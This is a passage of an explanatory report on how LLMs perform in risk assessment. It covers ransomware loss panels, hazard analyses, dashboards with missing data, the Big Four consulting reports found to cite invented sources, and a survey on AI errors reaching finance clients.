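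Disagreement within a panel was a poor guide to how uncertain an estimate was. In the ransomware study, different personas using the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before the mediator's summary and 0.5 after it. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. A bank that wants a second opinion should therefore use another model rather than another persona, and look at the estimates made before the discussion.

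### The ambiguous ransom question

One large disagreement in the ransomware study came from the wording of a question. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The panellists then estimated the average ransom "across all successful attacks" when attackers had help from an LLM.

There were two possible starting points. One was the $550,000 paid by victims who pay, which the human experts used. The other was the average over all victims, including the 70% who pay nothing:

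0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

Four of the five panellists in each LLM panel started from $165,000, so the LLMs' ransom estimates seemed much lower than the human experts'. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every panellist's first estimate for the least capable LLM was within 6% of $550,000. For the most capable LLM, Opus 4.1 still gave higher figures than the human experts.

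The LLMs' reading was reasonable given the wording, but it could have caused a serious error. If the risk model later multiplied their answer by the 30% payment rate, it would apply that rate twice and get $49,500 per attack instead of $165,000.

The discussion made Opus 4.1's estimates worse. Only one of its panellists had interpreted the question as intended, and after the mediator told it that its estimate was unusually high, it lowered the figure from $575,000 to $275,000. The other Opus panellists' calculation appeared only in their longer reasoning traces, so a reviewer who checked only the written reasons in the final report would have missed the cause.

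### LLMs gave lower supplier risk scores than people

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) compared five LLMs with 50 people working in security and IT. Each read a fictional supplier's answers to 18 security questions and rated the risk of each answer from 0 to 10. The LLMs' average rating was 1.94 and the people's was 3.60. The two groups' average ratings for each answer had a correlation of 0.81, so they mostly agreed on which answers were riskier.

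The LLMs gave lower risk ratings than the people did. Pinto and colleagues conclude from this that LLMs underestimate risk, but the supplier is fictional and has no true level of risk to compare the ratings with. The people's ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. A few of the people were interns or junior staff, but the senior and specialist staff gave even higher ratings, averaging 3.87.

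The gap would still change how many supplier answers a bank investigates. If it investigated every answer with an average rating above 3, it would investigate 15 of the 18 using the people's ratings, but only three using the LLMs'.

In the tests on vulnerability reports, LLMs tended to overestimate severity. One possible explanation for both results is that LLMs rely too much on how a document presents its subject. A vulnerability report emphasises danger, while this supplier described its own controls in mostly positive terms. Neither study tested this explanation, but a bank could do so by giving a model the same facts worded positively and negatively.

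Fine-tuning can improve an LLM's risk analysis. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos*, a 2025 work on AI in secure software engineering, reports that human experts were more accurate than a general-purpose LLM at preliminary security risk analysis, but that a model fine-tuned on a small set of examples did better than six of the seven experts.

### Hazard analyses scored by experts

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes two methods engineers use to find scenarios systematically. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines an industrial process for problems that could endanger people or equipment. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers consider each way a component could fail and predict the effects. Engineers use a third method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed,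 for example because a controller gives a command at the wrong time.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs, including GPT-4o, the same diagram of an industrial plant. All four produced HAZOP worksheets that closely resembled an expert's, with F1 similarity scores above 86%. But only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, so an engineer would have to pick those out. For safeguards, the models relied heavily on procedures and proposed few other kinds of protection.

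This is some of the clearest evidence that a risk document can look right while most of its content is wrong. It comes from one diagram and old models, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The warning about similarity scores should still apply, because a worksheet can score well for resembling an expert's and still contain errors in reasoning.

*From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) found a similar contrast with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers asked it to write two scenarios in which a tube bursts in a nuclear power plant, and then to analyse how the operators might make mistakes. They judged the scenarios technically coherent, but noticed that two of the pressure settings might belong to different plant designs. Each setting could be realistic on its own, but a plant with both might be impossible.

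Two experts in the analysis method then reviewed the model's work. The model had skipped required steps, mixed in terms from other methods and named the "dominant failure modes" before anyone had calculated a probability. Some of the criticism was about format, and one comment described the human errors the model listed as "not incorrect". The claim about dominant failures is more serious because it ranked them without any calculation. Hildebrandt and Arigi tested only one model on one type of accident and gave it no information about a real plant.

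Results for STPA are mixed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working alone, did not consider the system as a whole or build on their own earlier answers. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which applied STPA to emergency braking and electricity management, also found that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention, but concluded that it could outperform human experts if people designed the process carefully.

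LLMs can also suggest failure modes that human analysts miss. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) cites work by Xu in which ChatGPT did this, though people still decided which failure modes were real and important. An LLM that produces many invalid scenarios could therefore be useful if the valid ones are new and checking takes little effort.

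Scoring an LLM's list can't reveal how many hazards are missing from it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that people who read an AI's analysis first may search less widely for hazards it left out. Suppose an analyst working alone would find 60% of the hazards and an AI would independently find 40%. Together they would find

1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 76%

If reading the AI's list first reduced the analyst's share to 30%, the two would find only 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%, less than the analyst would have found alone. Siddique suggests that people do their own analysis first and then ask the AI what they missed. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

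### Using AI to challenge a human estimate

Banks use scenarios to plan for operational losses, such as those from fraud, system failures and cyberattacks. *Industrialising the challenge process*, a sponsored interview that Risk.net published in 2026, describes a method for making these scenarios easier to question. The interviewees are Patrick Naim, who heads the consultancy Elseware, and Nedim Baruh of JPMorganChase. The method has three parts:

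- **Exposure** is what the event could affect, such as products, systems or transactions.
- **Occurrence** is the probability that the event happens.
- **Impact** is the cost if it does.

Suppose a bank sells 20 products, each with a 5% yearly chance of a mis-selling scandal that would cost £2 million. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × £2 million = £2 million a year. Raising the probability to 10% doubles the expected loss, and the reason is clear from the calculation.

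Naim stresses that the exposed units should be independent. If the bank used the same misleading sales script for all 20 products, one mistake could affect them all. The expected loss would still be £2 million a year, but the bank would have a 5% chance of losing £40 million at once. With independent products, a loss that large would be practically impossible.

Naim argues that using an LLM to write or quantify a scenario directly would be unstable because its answers vary. He proposes starting with a human estimate, such as a 5% chance of a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack that disrupts services for more than four hours. In a DDoS attack, many computers flood a service with traffic. The AI then looks for evidence against the estimate, in three steps:

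1. It searches for relevant sources, such as surveys of attacks on banks.
2. It compares each source with the exact event in the estimate.
3. It decides whether the source supports the estimate, contradicts it or is irrelevant.

The second step matters most. For example, a survey might report 300 DDoS attacks on 200 banks in a year, or 1.5 per bank, which makes a 5% estimate look far too low. But if only six of the attacks disrupted services for more than four hours, the rate for the event being estimated is about 3% per bank.

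This approach gives the human expert something specific to answer and lets a reviewer check the sources. It also has weaknesses, which showed up in tests on other tasks. LLMs extracting facts from threat reports often mistook background for relevant evidence, and in alert triage a model treated empty searches as a sign that nothing was wrong. If the AI finds nothing that contradicts the 5% estimate, the estimate may be right, or the search may have been poor. Starting from the human figure could also keep everyone's estimates too close to it.

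The interview gives no test results, and Elseware is promoting its own tool, TrustAgent, which Naim describes as more of a research framework than a product. Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that Naim's concern about instability is only partly right. LLM panels gave fairly consistent probabilities when they had good evidence, but their answers to open-ended questions, such as how many attackers there would be, varied greatly between models.

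### Separating the people who write scenarios from those who price them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different division of work for estimating the risk of catastrophes that have never happened, such as a terrorist using AI to make a nerve agent. One group writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The organiser publishes the scenario and the updated risk estimate, and the process repeats with a new scenario.

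The purpose of the writing is to find risks that nobody has priced because they aren't in the historical record. In the simplest version of the model, an analyst who doesn't take part in this process underestimates the expected yearly loss from an imagined risk by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of the risk anyway, λ is how often the event happens per year and ξ is its average cost. For an event with a 2% yearly rate, a cost of £50 million and a 30% chance that the analyst would have thought of it, the gap is 0.7 × 0.02 × £50 million = £700,000 a year.

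Separating the two groups is meant to prevent the opposite error, in which writers who have spent weeks on a catastrophe come to think it likely. Underwriters who didn't write the scenario can judge it sceptically and give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this fails if the underwriters share the writers' alarm, in which case an analyst who had ignored the scenario might estimate the risk more accurately.

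The argument is mathematical and has not been tested in an experiment. The formula also assumes the underwriters' estimates are correct, and a later version assumes that errors in their loss estimates average to zero. That is hard to check for events that have never happened.

An exercise run by the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program inspired the proposal. The program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 am on a particular Tuesday. The details help insurers calculate the damage because they can look up which insured buildings are downwind. But the program didn't ask insurers to estimate a probability, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

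The same details make it harder to estimate probability. A bomb has almost no chance of going off on exactly that corner at exactly that time, so underwriters would have to price a broader event, such as a radioactive bomb going off in any large US city that year. Carpenter and colleagues also want scenarios with rich causal detail, which misled the forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Such detail could mislead underwriters too, even if they had no part in writing the scenario. One precaution would be to ask them for the probability of the broader event before they see the full scenario.

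## Risk dashboards built on incomplete data

Unlike scenarios, most figures on a risk dashboard describe past events, so they have true values that someone could find out. The displayed values can still be far from the true ones when some data is missing.

### How missing data disappear

A fictional company asks each of its 100 business units to report every quarter whether it had a cyber incident. This quarter 60 units report, and 12 of them had an incident. The dashboard shows 20.0%. Five steps lead to that number, and missing data can disappear at each of them:

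1. The company collects the reports. Forty units send nothing, perhaps because nothing happened, or because their staff are busy dealing with an incident.
2. An analyst or an AI model classifies each report as "incident" or "no incident". Without an option for unclear reports, a vague one goes into one of the two groups and looks as certain as the rest.
3. Software aggregates the answers. Databases normally skip blank cells when they calculate an average, which gives 12/60, or 20%. If somebody has filled the blanks with zeros, the same calculation gives 12/100, or 12%.
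4. The company scores the result. If its rule is green up to 25%, amber up to 40% and red above that, 20% counts as green.
5. The dashboard displays a green tile with one number on it and no count of units.

The decimal place is false precision, since one more unit with an incident would raise the figure by 1.7 percentage points.

### Sampling error, missing reports and wrong labels

Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and the group it comes from. If the 60 units were a random sample from a very large group, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12% to 32%. For a company with 100 units, the interval would be narrower, roughly 14% to 28%, because the sample includes more than half of them.

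But nobody picked these 60 units at random, and their reasons for reporting may be connected with whether they had an incident. Without any information about the other 40, the company can only work out the extremes. If n units exist, r of them report and k of those had an incident, the true share lies between

k/n and (k + n − r)/n

Here the range is from 12/100 to (12 + 40)/100, or 12% to 52%. Both ranges start at 12% by coincidence. The table shows how the answer depends on the units that did not report.

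| Assumption about the 40 silent units | Incidents among them | Share of all 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| None had an incident | 0 | 12% |
| Same rate as the units that reported | 8 | 20% |
| Twice that rate | 16 | 28% |
| All had an incident | 40 | 52% |

The dashboard's 20% is correct only on the second assumption, which nobody stated or checked.

The range is as wide as the share of units that are missing, here 40 percentage points, so a larger company with the same reporting rate doesn't get a narrower one. If 6,000 of 10,000 units reported and 1,200 of those had an incident, the conventional margin of error would shrink to about one point either way. That would make the 20% figure look very reliable, but the true share could still be anywhere from 12% to 52%.

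The company can narrow the range by finding out more about the silent units. Suppose it phones ten of the 40, chosen at random, and finds that four had an incident. The best estimate for all 100 units becomes 12 + 0.4 × 40, or 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 39%. The range is now half as wide, and 20% was probably too low.

Wrong labels are a separate problem that collecting the other 40 reports would not fix. Suppose two of the 12 units had only a false alarm, while five of the other 48 had a real incident that somebody filed as an IT fault, as happened with the data theft at the fictional bank. The true count among the 60 is then 12 − 2 + 5 = 15, or 25%. The range for all 100 units becomes 15% to 55%, rather than the earlier 12% to 52%, which assumed that every label was right.

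### How AI can hide the gaps

Some companies use a predictive model to fill in missing values. A model trained on the 60 reports might predict incidents in about eight of the 40 units that did not report. The dashboard would still show 20%, but now with "100 of 100 units" beside it. Software that treated the predictions as real reports would also narrow the confidence interval from 12–32% to about 13–29%, without any new data. If the model instead gave each unit its single most likely answer, it could fill in "no incident" for all 40, because each unit probably had none, and the share would drop to 12%.

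Filling gaps can be sensible when the company knows something relevant about the units that didn't report, such as their size or past incidents. But the dashboard should label the filled values as estimates, and the range should still reflect how wrong they might be.

A tool that turns plain-language questions into database queries can hide the gaps too. If someone asks what share of units had an incident, an LLM could write a query that divides by 60 or by 100, and either would run without an error. If the query links the list of units to the list of reports and keeps only the matches, which is the default in most databases, the 40 units without reports drop out before the calculation. A reader who sees only the answer can't tell which total the query used. A company could test its tool by giving it a small table with known gaps and checking whether its answers mention them.

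An LLM that writes the commentary under the chart can remove any remaining warning that the data is incomplete. It can easily turn "Twelve of the 60 units that reported had an incident" into "one in five of our units had an incident", which is a claim about all 100 units, including the 40 that did not report.

Some evidence suggests that LLMs drop qualifications in this way. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to list how organisations had responded to AI incidents described in news articles. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then compared the 375 statements extracted from a random sample of 100 articles with the original text, and classified 325 (86.7%) as faithful. Most of the other 50 described the right action but left out the article's hedging or attribution, so a company's claim about what it had done might appear as fact.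 The errors were concentrated in non-English articles. Because an LLM did the checking and news articles differ from risk data, the exact rate may not carry over to dashboards.

### Early trials on risk registers

Two small projects at Aalto University tested LLMs on real risk registers. Both worked with Inclus, a Finnish company whose software lets a group identify risks together, rate each one for qualities such as likelihood and impact, and add comments. A single project in the software can produce hundreds or thousands of ratings and comments, and the software already offered AI-written summaries of them.

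In the earlier project, *Using generative AI in the risk assessment process*, four students (Begantsova, Echriti and colleagues, 2024) looked for better ways to give this material to GPT-4, because LLMs may misread numbers or fail to connect them with the comments that explain them. Their planned tests used both "strict" questions whose answers anyone can check against the ratings, such as which three risks have the highest impact, and "soft" ones whose answers can't be checked this way, such as a request for a summary. A summary would fail if it stated facts that nobody could verify from the data or ignored the key risks.

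The rule about ignored risks matters for dashboards because a summary can leave out the main risk even when every sentence in it is true. To check for such omissions, someone has to decide what the key risks are before reading the summary.

The students also warned that low-quality ratings, such as ones without comments, could worsen an LLM's answers if Inclus connected it to a database of past projects. But removing those ratings would make the answers depend on the participants who had time to write comments, and they may not see the risks as the others do.

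In *Improving risk registers with an AI assistant*, Westergård (2025) tested an assistant that could read a register, search a collection of documents and propose changes. In a case study of Inclus's own register, the assistant suggested merging duplicate risks, making descriptions consistent and adding missing risks. Participants said in a survey that the register became more complete, accurate and up to date. The assistant still hallucinated, and Westergård concluded that a user must confirm every change.

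This evidence is encouraging but weak. It comes from one company, which sells risk management software and hosted the research, and the survey recorded participants' opinions. Nobody has a full list of the company's real risks to compare the register with. Merging entries can also change a dashboard that counts them. If the assistant merged six entries about one supplier into one, the supplier's share of the register would fall even though the risk had not changed.

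### Published dashboards that rely on AI labels

Published work can have both missing data and wrong labels. MIT offers an interactive chart of the risks that AI laws and policies address. An LLM rated how well each of about 1,000 documents covered each type of risk in MIT's own classification. The documents came from AGORA, a collection kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure and loss of privacy were among the risks covered by the most documents, while environmental harm, the concentration of power and risks from several AI systems interacting were among those covered least.

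Most of the documents in AGORA are in English and come from the United States, mainly from the federal government, and many are only proposals. MIT therefore warns against treating the results as a picture of AI governance worldwide. For example, they don't establish that governments around the world are neglecting environmental harm from AI. The chart lets users filter by jurisdiction, but a short bar for another country might only mean that AGORA contains few of its documents.

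The LLM's labels also tended to give documents too much credit for covering a risk when they contained language about governance. Governance failure was one of the most covered risks, perhaps partly because of this error. MIT advises readers to use the scores as a guide to broad patterns, not as precise measurements. This is good practice, but the advice is separate from the bars, so people can copy the chart into a presentation without it.

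The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news reports about harm from AI. One entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*, is based on a company's warning that businesses are adopting AI agents faster than they can control them. No harm had occurred, so the monitor labelled the entry a "hazard" rather than an "incident". It also listed the type of harm as "Economic/Property" and the affected party as "Business". The OECD marks the entry's summary and the reasoning behind the label as AI-generated.

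The hazard label looks right under the monitor's definitions. But a chart of all entries by type of harm would be misleading if it didn't separate hazards from incidents, because a company's prediction would count as much as a real loss.

Popchanovska and colleagues analysed articles from the OECD monitor and two other public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Together these contained 9,705 entries, 72% of them from the OECD. This total doesn't match the number of incidents, because the researchers kept duplicates and the databases leave out events that no journalist covered. An event recorded in all three databases therefore counts three times. The databases also define an incident differently.

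One label in the dataset shows how missing information can be mistaken for a finding. When GPT-5-mini found no response to the incident in an article, it recorded "No mitigation taken". That left 2,803 entries, or 29%, without a recorded response. Each entry relied on a single article, and one published soon after an event can't mention a recall or a lawsuit that came months later. In a few cases the article was no longer available, so the model had little or nothing to read. A dashboard could easily misreport these entries as showing that organisations did nothing after 29% of AI incidents. "No response found in this article" would be a more accurate label.

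The model seems to have labeled the articles accurately. In the sample that Claude Opus 5.5 checked, all 26 "No mitigation taken" labels were consistent with the text, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of about 10%. A company that tested only a model's labeling accuracy would therefore miss the larger problem of information missing from the documents.

News coverage also affects which responses to AI incidents appear in the data. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that lawsuits, fines and public statements tend to reach the press, while retraining a model or changing how staff monitor it usually stays inside the company. A pie chart of responses may therefore make companies look more focused on courts and publicity than they are.

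### What supervisors found in banks

During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks' computer systems could not combine risk data well enough for the banks to manage their risks. In response, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, issued principles in 2013 known as BCBS 239. They cover, among other things, whether risk data are complete, whether reports are accurate and how quickly a bank can produce them.

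The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) contains the latest ratings, based on data from June 2022. Supervisors rated 31 of the world's most important banks on each principle, from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully compliant). Only two banks fully complied with every principle, and no principle had full compliance from all 31 banks. The target date for compliance had passed about seven years earlier.

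The individual ratings were better, with most banks scoring 3 or 4 across the principles, where a 3 means that only minor work remains. But the average rating rose by just 0.03 points between 2019 and 2022, according to an analysis by the consultancy PwC cited by the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2026). Ratings for timeliness and report accuracy fell, and those for completeness barely changed. The Basel Committee acknowledges that stricter inspections may explain some of the decline, and the pandemic had also exposed weaknesses that supervisors had not known about.

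Like a dashboard figure, these averages can hide differences between banks. On governance, the share of banks with the top rating rose between 2019 and 2022, but the average fell slightly because more banks received a 2 and one fell to a 1. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that little had changed and miss that the banks had moved further apart.

The main causes were old, fragmented computer systems and reliance on manual work. Several banks also could not fully trace their data back to the source and lacked common definitions, so two subsidiaries might record the same event in different ways. Some boards did not fund the repairs because they gave data problems too little attention.

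The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) is a newsletter based on discussions with supervisors and banks, and contains no new ratings. According to the newsletter, some banks still have major difficulty producing complete and accurate reports at short notice, particularly in a crisis. A board most needs the figures during a crisis, but the worst-hit units in the fictional company might stop reporting then.

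The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and reviews them every year. Its *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), which covers 105 banks, reports that internal governance and risk management improved but that structural weaknesses persist in how banks combine and report risk data. The ECB tells banks to fix material weaknesses promptly.

None of these reviews measures the effect of AI. The 2022 ratings came before banks had widely adopted LLMs, and the Basel Committee found then that AI had made no material difference to this work. By 2026 the Committee thought that AI could help but was still at an early stage, and that its output would depend on good data. The ratings also assess banks' systems and controls, so they don't measure how many figures on a board's dashboard are wrong, or by how much. Given the ratings, many banks would probably struggle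 to work that out.

### What an honest dashboard would show

In place of "20.0%", the fictional company could show:

- 12 of the 60 units that reported had an incident (20%)
- 40 of 100 units have not reported
- possible range for all 100 units, if the reports are right: 12% to 52%

The tile should be grey, since the range includes green, amber and red. With a link to the names of the units that have not reported, the board would know whom to ask, and some of those units might be prompted to report.

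The number of reports matters for trends too. Suppose that only 90 units report the following quarter, and 18 of them had an incident. The headline figure is still 20%, so a line chart would be flat. But the possible range has grown from 18–28% to 12–52%, so the company knows much less about its incidents than it did before.

The range should affect a decision only if the limit falls within it. If the board has decided to pay for extra security once more than 25% of units have an incident, a reading of 20.0% is not enough to justify waiting. The share would be above the limit if at least 14 of the 40 silent units (35%) had an incident, which is quite possible if units in trouble are slow to report. It would be sensible to get more reports before deciding. If the limit were 60%, the board could safely ignore the missing reports, because even the worst case is below it.

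The Basel Committee likewise suggests that banks with known faults in their data treat the affected figures with more caution. The Committee also reports that practising urgent requests in quiet times can prepare a bank for a crisis. The fictional company could ask all 100 units for a report by the end of the day and count the replies.

Board members may dismiss a range of 12–52% as useless, or take its midpoint, 32%, as the best estimate, although nothing in the data makes 32% more likely than 20%. Others may focus on 52% and spend money on a problem the company doesn't have. To test whether a range leads to better decisions, researchers who know the true share would need to show some people only the single figure and others the range. Until a company has tried this with its own board, it could also report the number of missing units that would change the decision, here 14 of 40, which is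 easier to act on than a range.

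## Reported errors, surveys and workplace trials

Outsiders can check published reports more easily than internal dashboards, where missing data can mislead a board without anyone outside the company finding out. In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found invented or misused sources in reports by all Big Four accounting and consulting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The firms had already published the reports or delivered them to clients, so any checks they made had failed to stop the errors.

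### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

In December 2024, an Australian government department hired Deloitte to review whether the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, was working as intended. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that a Deloitte report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge alerted the media, according to Paoli (2025) in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*.

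Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations includes a journalist's list of four false references in a Deloitte report. Two were nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, one of which Deloitte cited on five pages. The third was an article that doesn't appear to exist. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney under a false title. Deloitte used it to justify a design principle for the system, although, according to the journalist, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judge.

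Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance. Its client had agreed to the use of AI to analyse the system's computer code. But at the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. They gave the AI the full list of sources and the draft citations, and it still produced false citations. Asking a model to complete a citation may lead it to invent missing details. One of the two tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models.

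Deloitte had trained the team to compare AI output with the original sources, but it wrote that this human review corrected some errors and missed others. It didn't give numbers, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether the reviewers caught most of the errors or only a few. Searching a library catalogue would probably have exposed the two books.

The client also missed the errors and learned of them from the journalist. Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had told its client what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, replied that nobody had told her department that AI was responsible. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked it to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, which it did. The Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly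 refund over AI report bungle* (2025) gives the contract's value as A$440,000, so the refund was about 22% of the total.

Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review of the whole report, and the firm issued a corrected version in September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That is plausible for findings based on the computer code, but the legal parts of the report depended more on the sources, and Deloitte was judging its own work.

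The corrected version also disclosed that AI had been used on the code. In its letter listing the changes, Deloitte did not mention any disclosure of the AI work that had caused the errors.

In a second case, false sources affected the analysis more directly. Fortune (2025) reported that a 526-page Deloitte report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador drew on made-up academic papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. The report advised the province's health department during a shortage of doctors and nurses. The Independent, a local news outlet, found the errors about six months after the government released the report.

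### EY's report on loyalty fraud

EY Canada's *Points of Attack* is closer to ordinary risk analysis. It covers cyber threats and fraud in loyalty schemes, such as airline miles, and lists three EY employees as its authors. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, describes in *Chasing the Hallucinations* how it checked the report's sources. Raconteur reported that 16 of the 27 citations were to sources that did not exist and another four "may not exist online".

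The report's figures also contradict each other. Its summary values all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and estimates that 30% to 50% of them go unused, which would be $60 billion to $100 billion. Six pages later, it values the unused points alone at $200 billion. An insurer estimating how much fraudsters could steal would get an answer two to three times as high from the later figure for unused points as from the summary's.

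Another figure has the wrong dates. One page gives an 89% rise in fraud attacks since 2019, while another gives the same rise between 2018 and 2019. GPTZero found a real source that partly supports the second version. An analyst who read only the page with the first version would think the figure described recent years.

EY may not have generated all of the false sources. One was a nonexistent McKinsey report, which a post on the website of Financial IT, a small British magazine, had cited under the same title six months earlier. The errors could also spread from EY's report. The Canberra Times mentioned it in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried, and ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all cited the report when asked about loyalty fraud. A bank that found one of the report's figures through a chatbot would see EY as the source and might not check any further.

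EY's consultants had used the study to promote cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* reports that EY removed the study after the investigation and said it was reviewing why it had published it. The article misstates the $200 billion figure as $200 million.

### KPMG's case studies

KPMG's October 2025 report *Total Experience* gave examples of companies and public bodies that were supposedly using AI agents. A second GPTZero investigation in the same series, also called *Chasing the Hallucinations*, found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had wrong titles, authors or dates, and 12 were too vague to trace.

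For the 33 citations that it could match to a source, GPTZero also judged whether the source supported KPMG's claim. Combining the two sets of judgements gives this table:

| Verdict on the citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated details | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but a correct citation clearly did not guarantee a correct claim. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported KPMG's claim, compared with six of the 16 that had hallucinated details. A reviewer who checked only that each source existed would have missed some of the worst errors.

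Many of these errors are misplaced facts, like those Qian found in LLM extractions from threat reports. For example, KPMG credited the Austrian electricity company Verbund with using AI agents to manage household energy, but the source was about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up whose software serves commercial and industrial users. KPMG also cited an article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, when the agents in the article were people.

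The Financial Times verified the errors, according to Business Today (2026). *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) explains that KPMG withdrew the report after organisations including UBS and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) said its claims about them were untrue. The UBS citation was one of the five accurate ones, but the article it pointed to did not describe an AI agent.

It is less clear which check failed at KPMG. GPTZero suspects, based on the pattern of errors, that an AI research tool found the examples and that nobody checked them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

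### How far to trust the detector

GPTZero benefits commercially from these investigations because each one advertises its citation checker. Its findings about individual citations are still good evidence, since anyone can look up the title and compare the citation with the source.

GPTZero's evidence that AI wrote the text is weaker. After KPMG, the company examined four PwC Middle East reports, including one on the cybersecurity of electric vehicles. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* lists fake footnotes and claims that nobody could verify. GPTZero's software gave one report an 84% chance of being entirely AI-generated. In that report, PwC claimed without evidence that governments in four countries relied on one of its products. The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* questions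 whether AI is the problem. A person writing marketing material could also make an unsupported claim.

Fortune (2026) reported GPTZero's claim that its citation checker is more than 99% accurate. GPTZero explains on its website that the tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, but also flags anything it cannot verify online, so it raises more false alarms than that figure suggests. If 10 of 1,000 citations were invented and the tool wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would catch about 10 invented citations and flag about 50 sound ones. Only about 17% of the flagged citations would be invented. A person would still have to check the results, as GPTZero's staff did for the EY and KPMG reports.

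Peer review is a stronger check than a consulting firm's, but it can also miss invented citations. GPTZero found some in peer-reviewed papers in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, September 2026) states that hallucination "remains untamed by even the world's largest accounting firms". Deloitte, at least, already had rules, training and a review step when it produced its faulty report.

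### What finance professionals believe

A survey published that month suggests that errors often get through in finance. Macabacus, which sells software for building financial models and presentations, surveyed its 75,000 users. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had. Randall does not say how many of the 75,000 users responded.

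Both headlines overstate what the survey question measured. Randall's presents individuals' beliefs as a fact about firms, although several respondents may work at the same firm and have the same error in mind. The press release's headline, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (Macabacus, 2026), omits internal decision-makers, whom the question also covered. Someone who found a mistake in a draft for their own director could have answered yes without any client seeing it.

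Many respondents didn't know of a particular error. Randall reports that 46% of the 62% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". That is about 29% of all respondents, which leaves 33% who may have had a specific error in mind. If the 46% was instead a share of everyone surveyed, only 16% would be left. Respondents who were confident that no error had got through could also be wrong, because errors can go unnoticed.

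Even if every belief were correct, the survey would not give an error rate. If each document has a probability q of taking an AI error to its reader, the chance of at least one error in n documents is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This reaches 62% when q is about 0.5% for someone who sends 200 documents a year, and when q is nearly 5% for someone who sends 20. The same survey result therefore fits error rates that differ by a factor of ten.

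The survey is more useful for describing how people work. Most respondents (87%) used AI at least weekly for models and presentations, and 85% spent half an hour or more checking AI content before it went to a client. Only 23% of firms had a full set of controls, including approved tools, accuracy checks and a structured review. Among respondents who used AI at least weekly, 36% worked at firms with no controls.

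Among junior staff, 43% said that AI had made them more confident in their work, compared with 29% of senior staff. Randall worries that this gap lets errors through. It could also help to catch them, because senior staff review the work and sceptical reviewers may check it more carefully.

Asked what would make them trust AI content more, 27% of survey respondents chose a full record of the AI's changes, 27% compulsory human review and 25% automatic checks in their existing tools. Macabacus has an interest in these answers, since it sells software to the same teams and its marketing chief used the results to argue for more safeguards. The answers are evidence of which safeguards respondents want, but not of whether those safeguards work.

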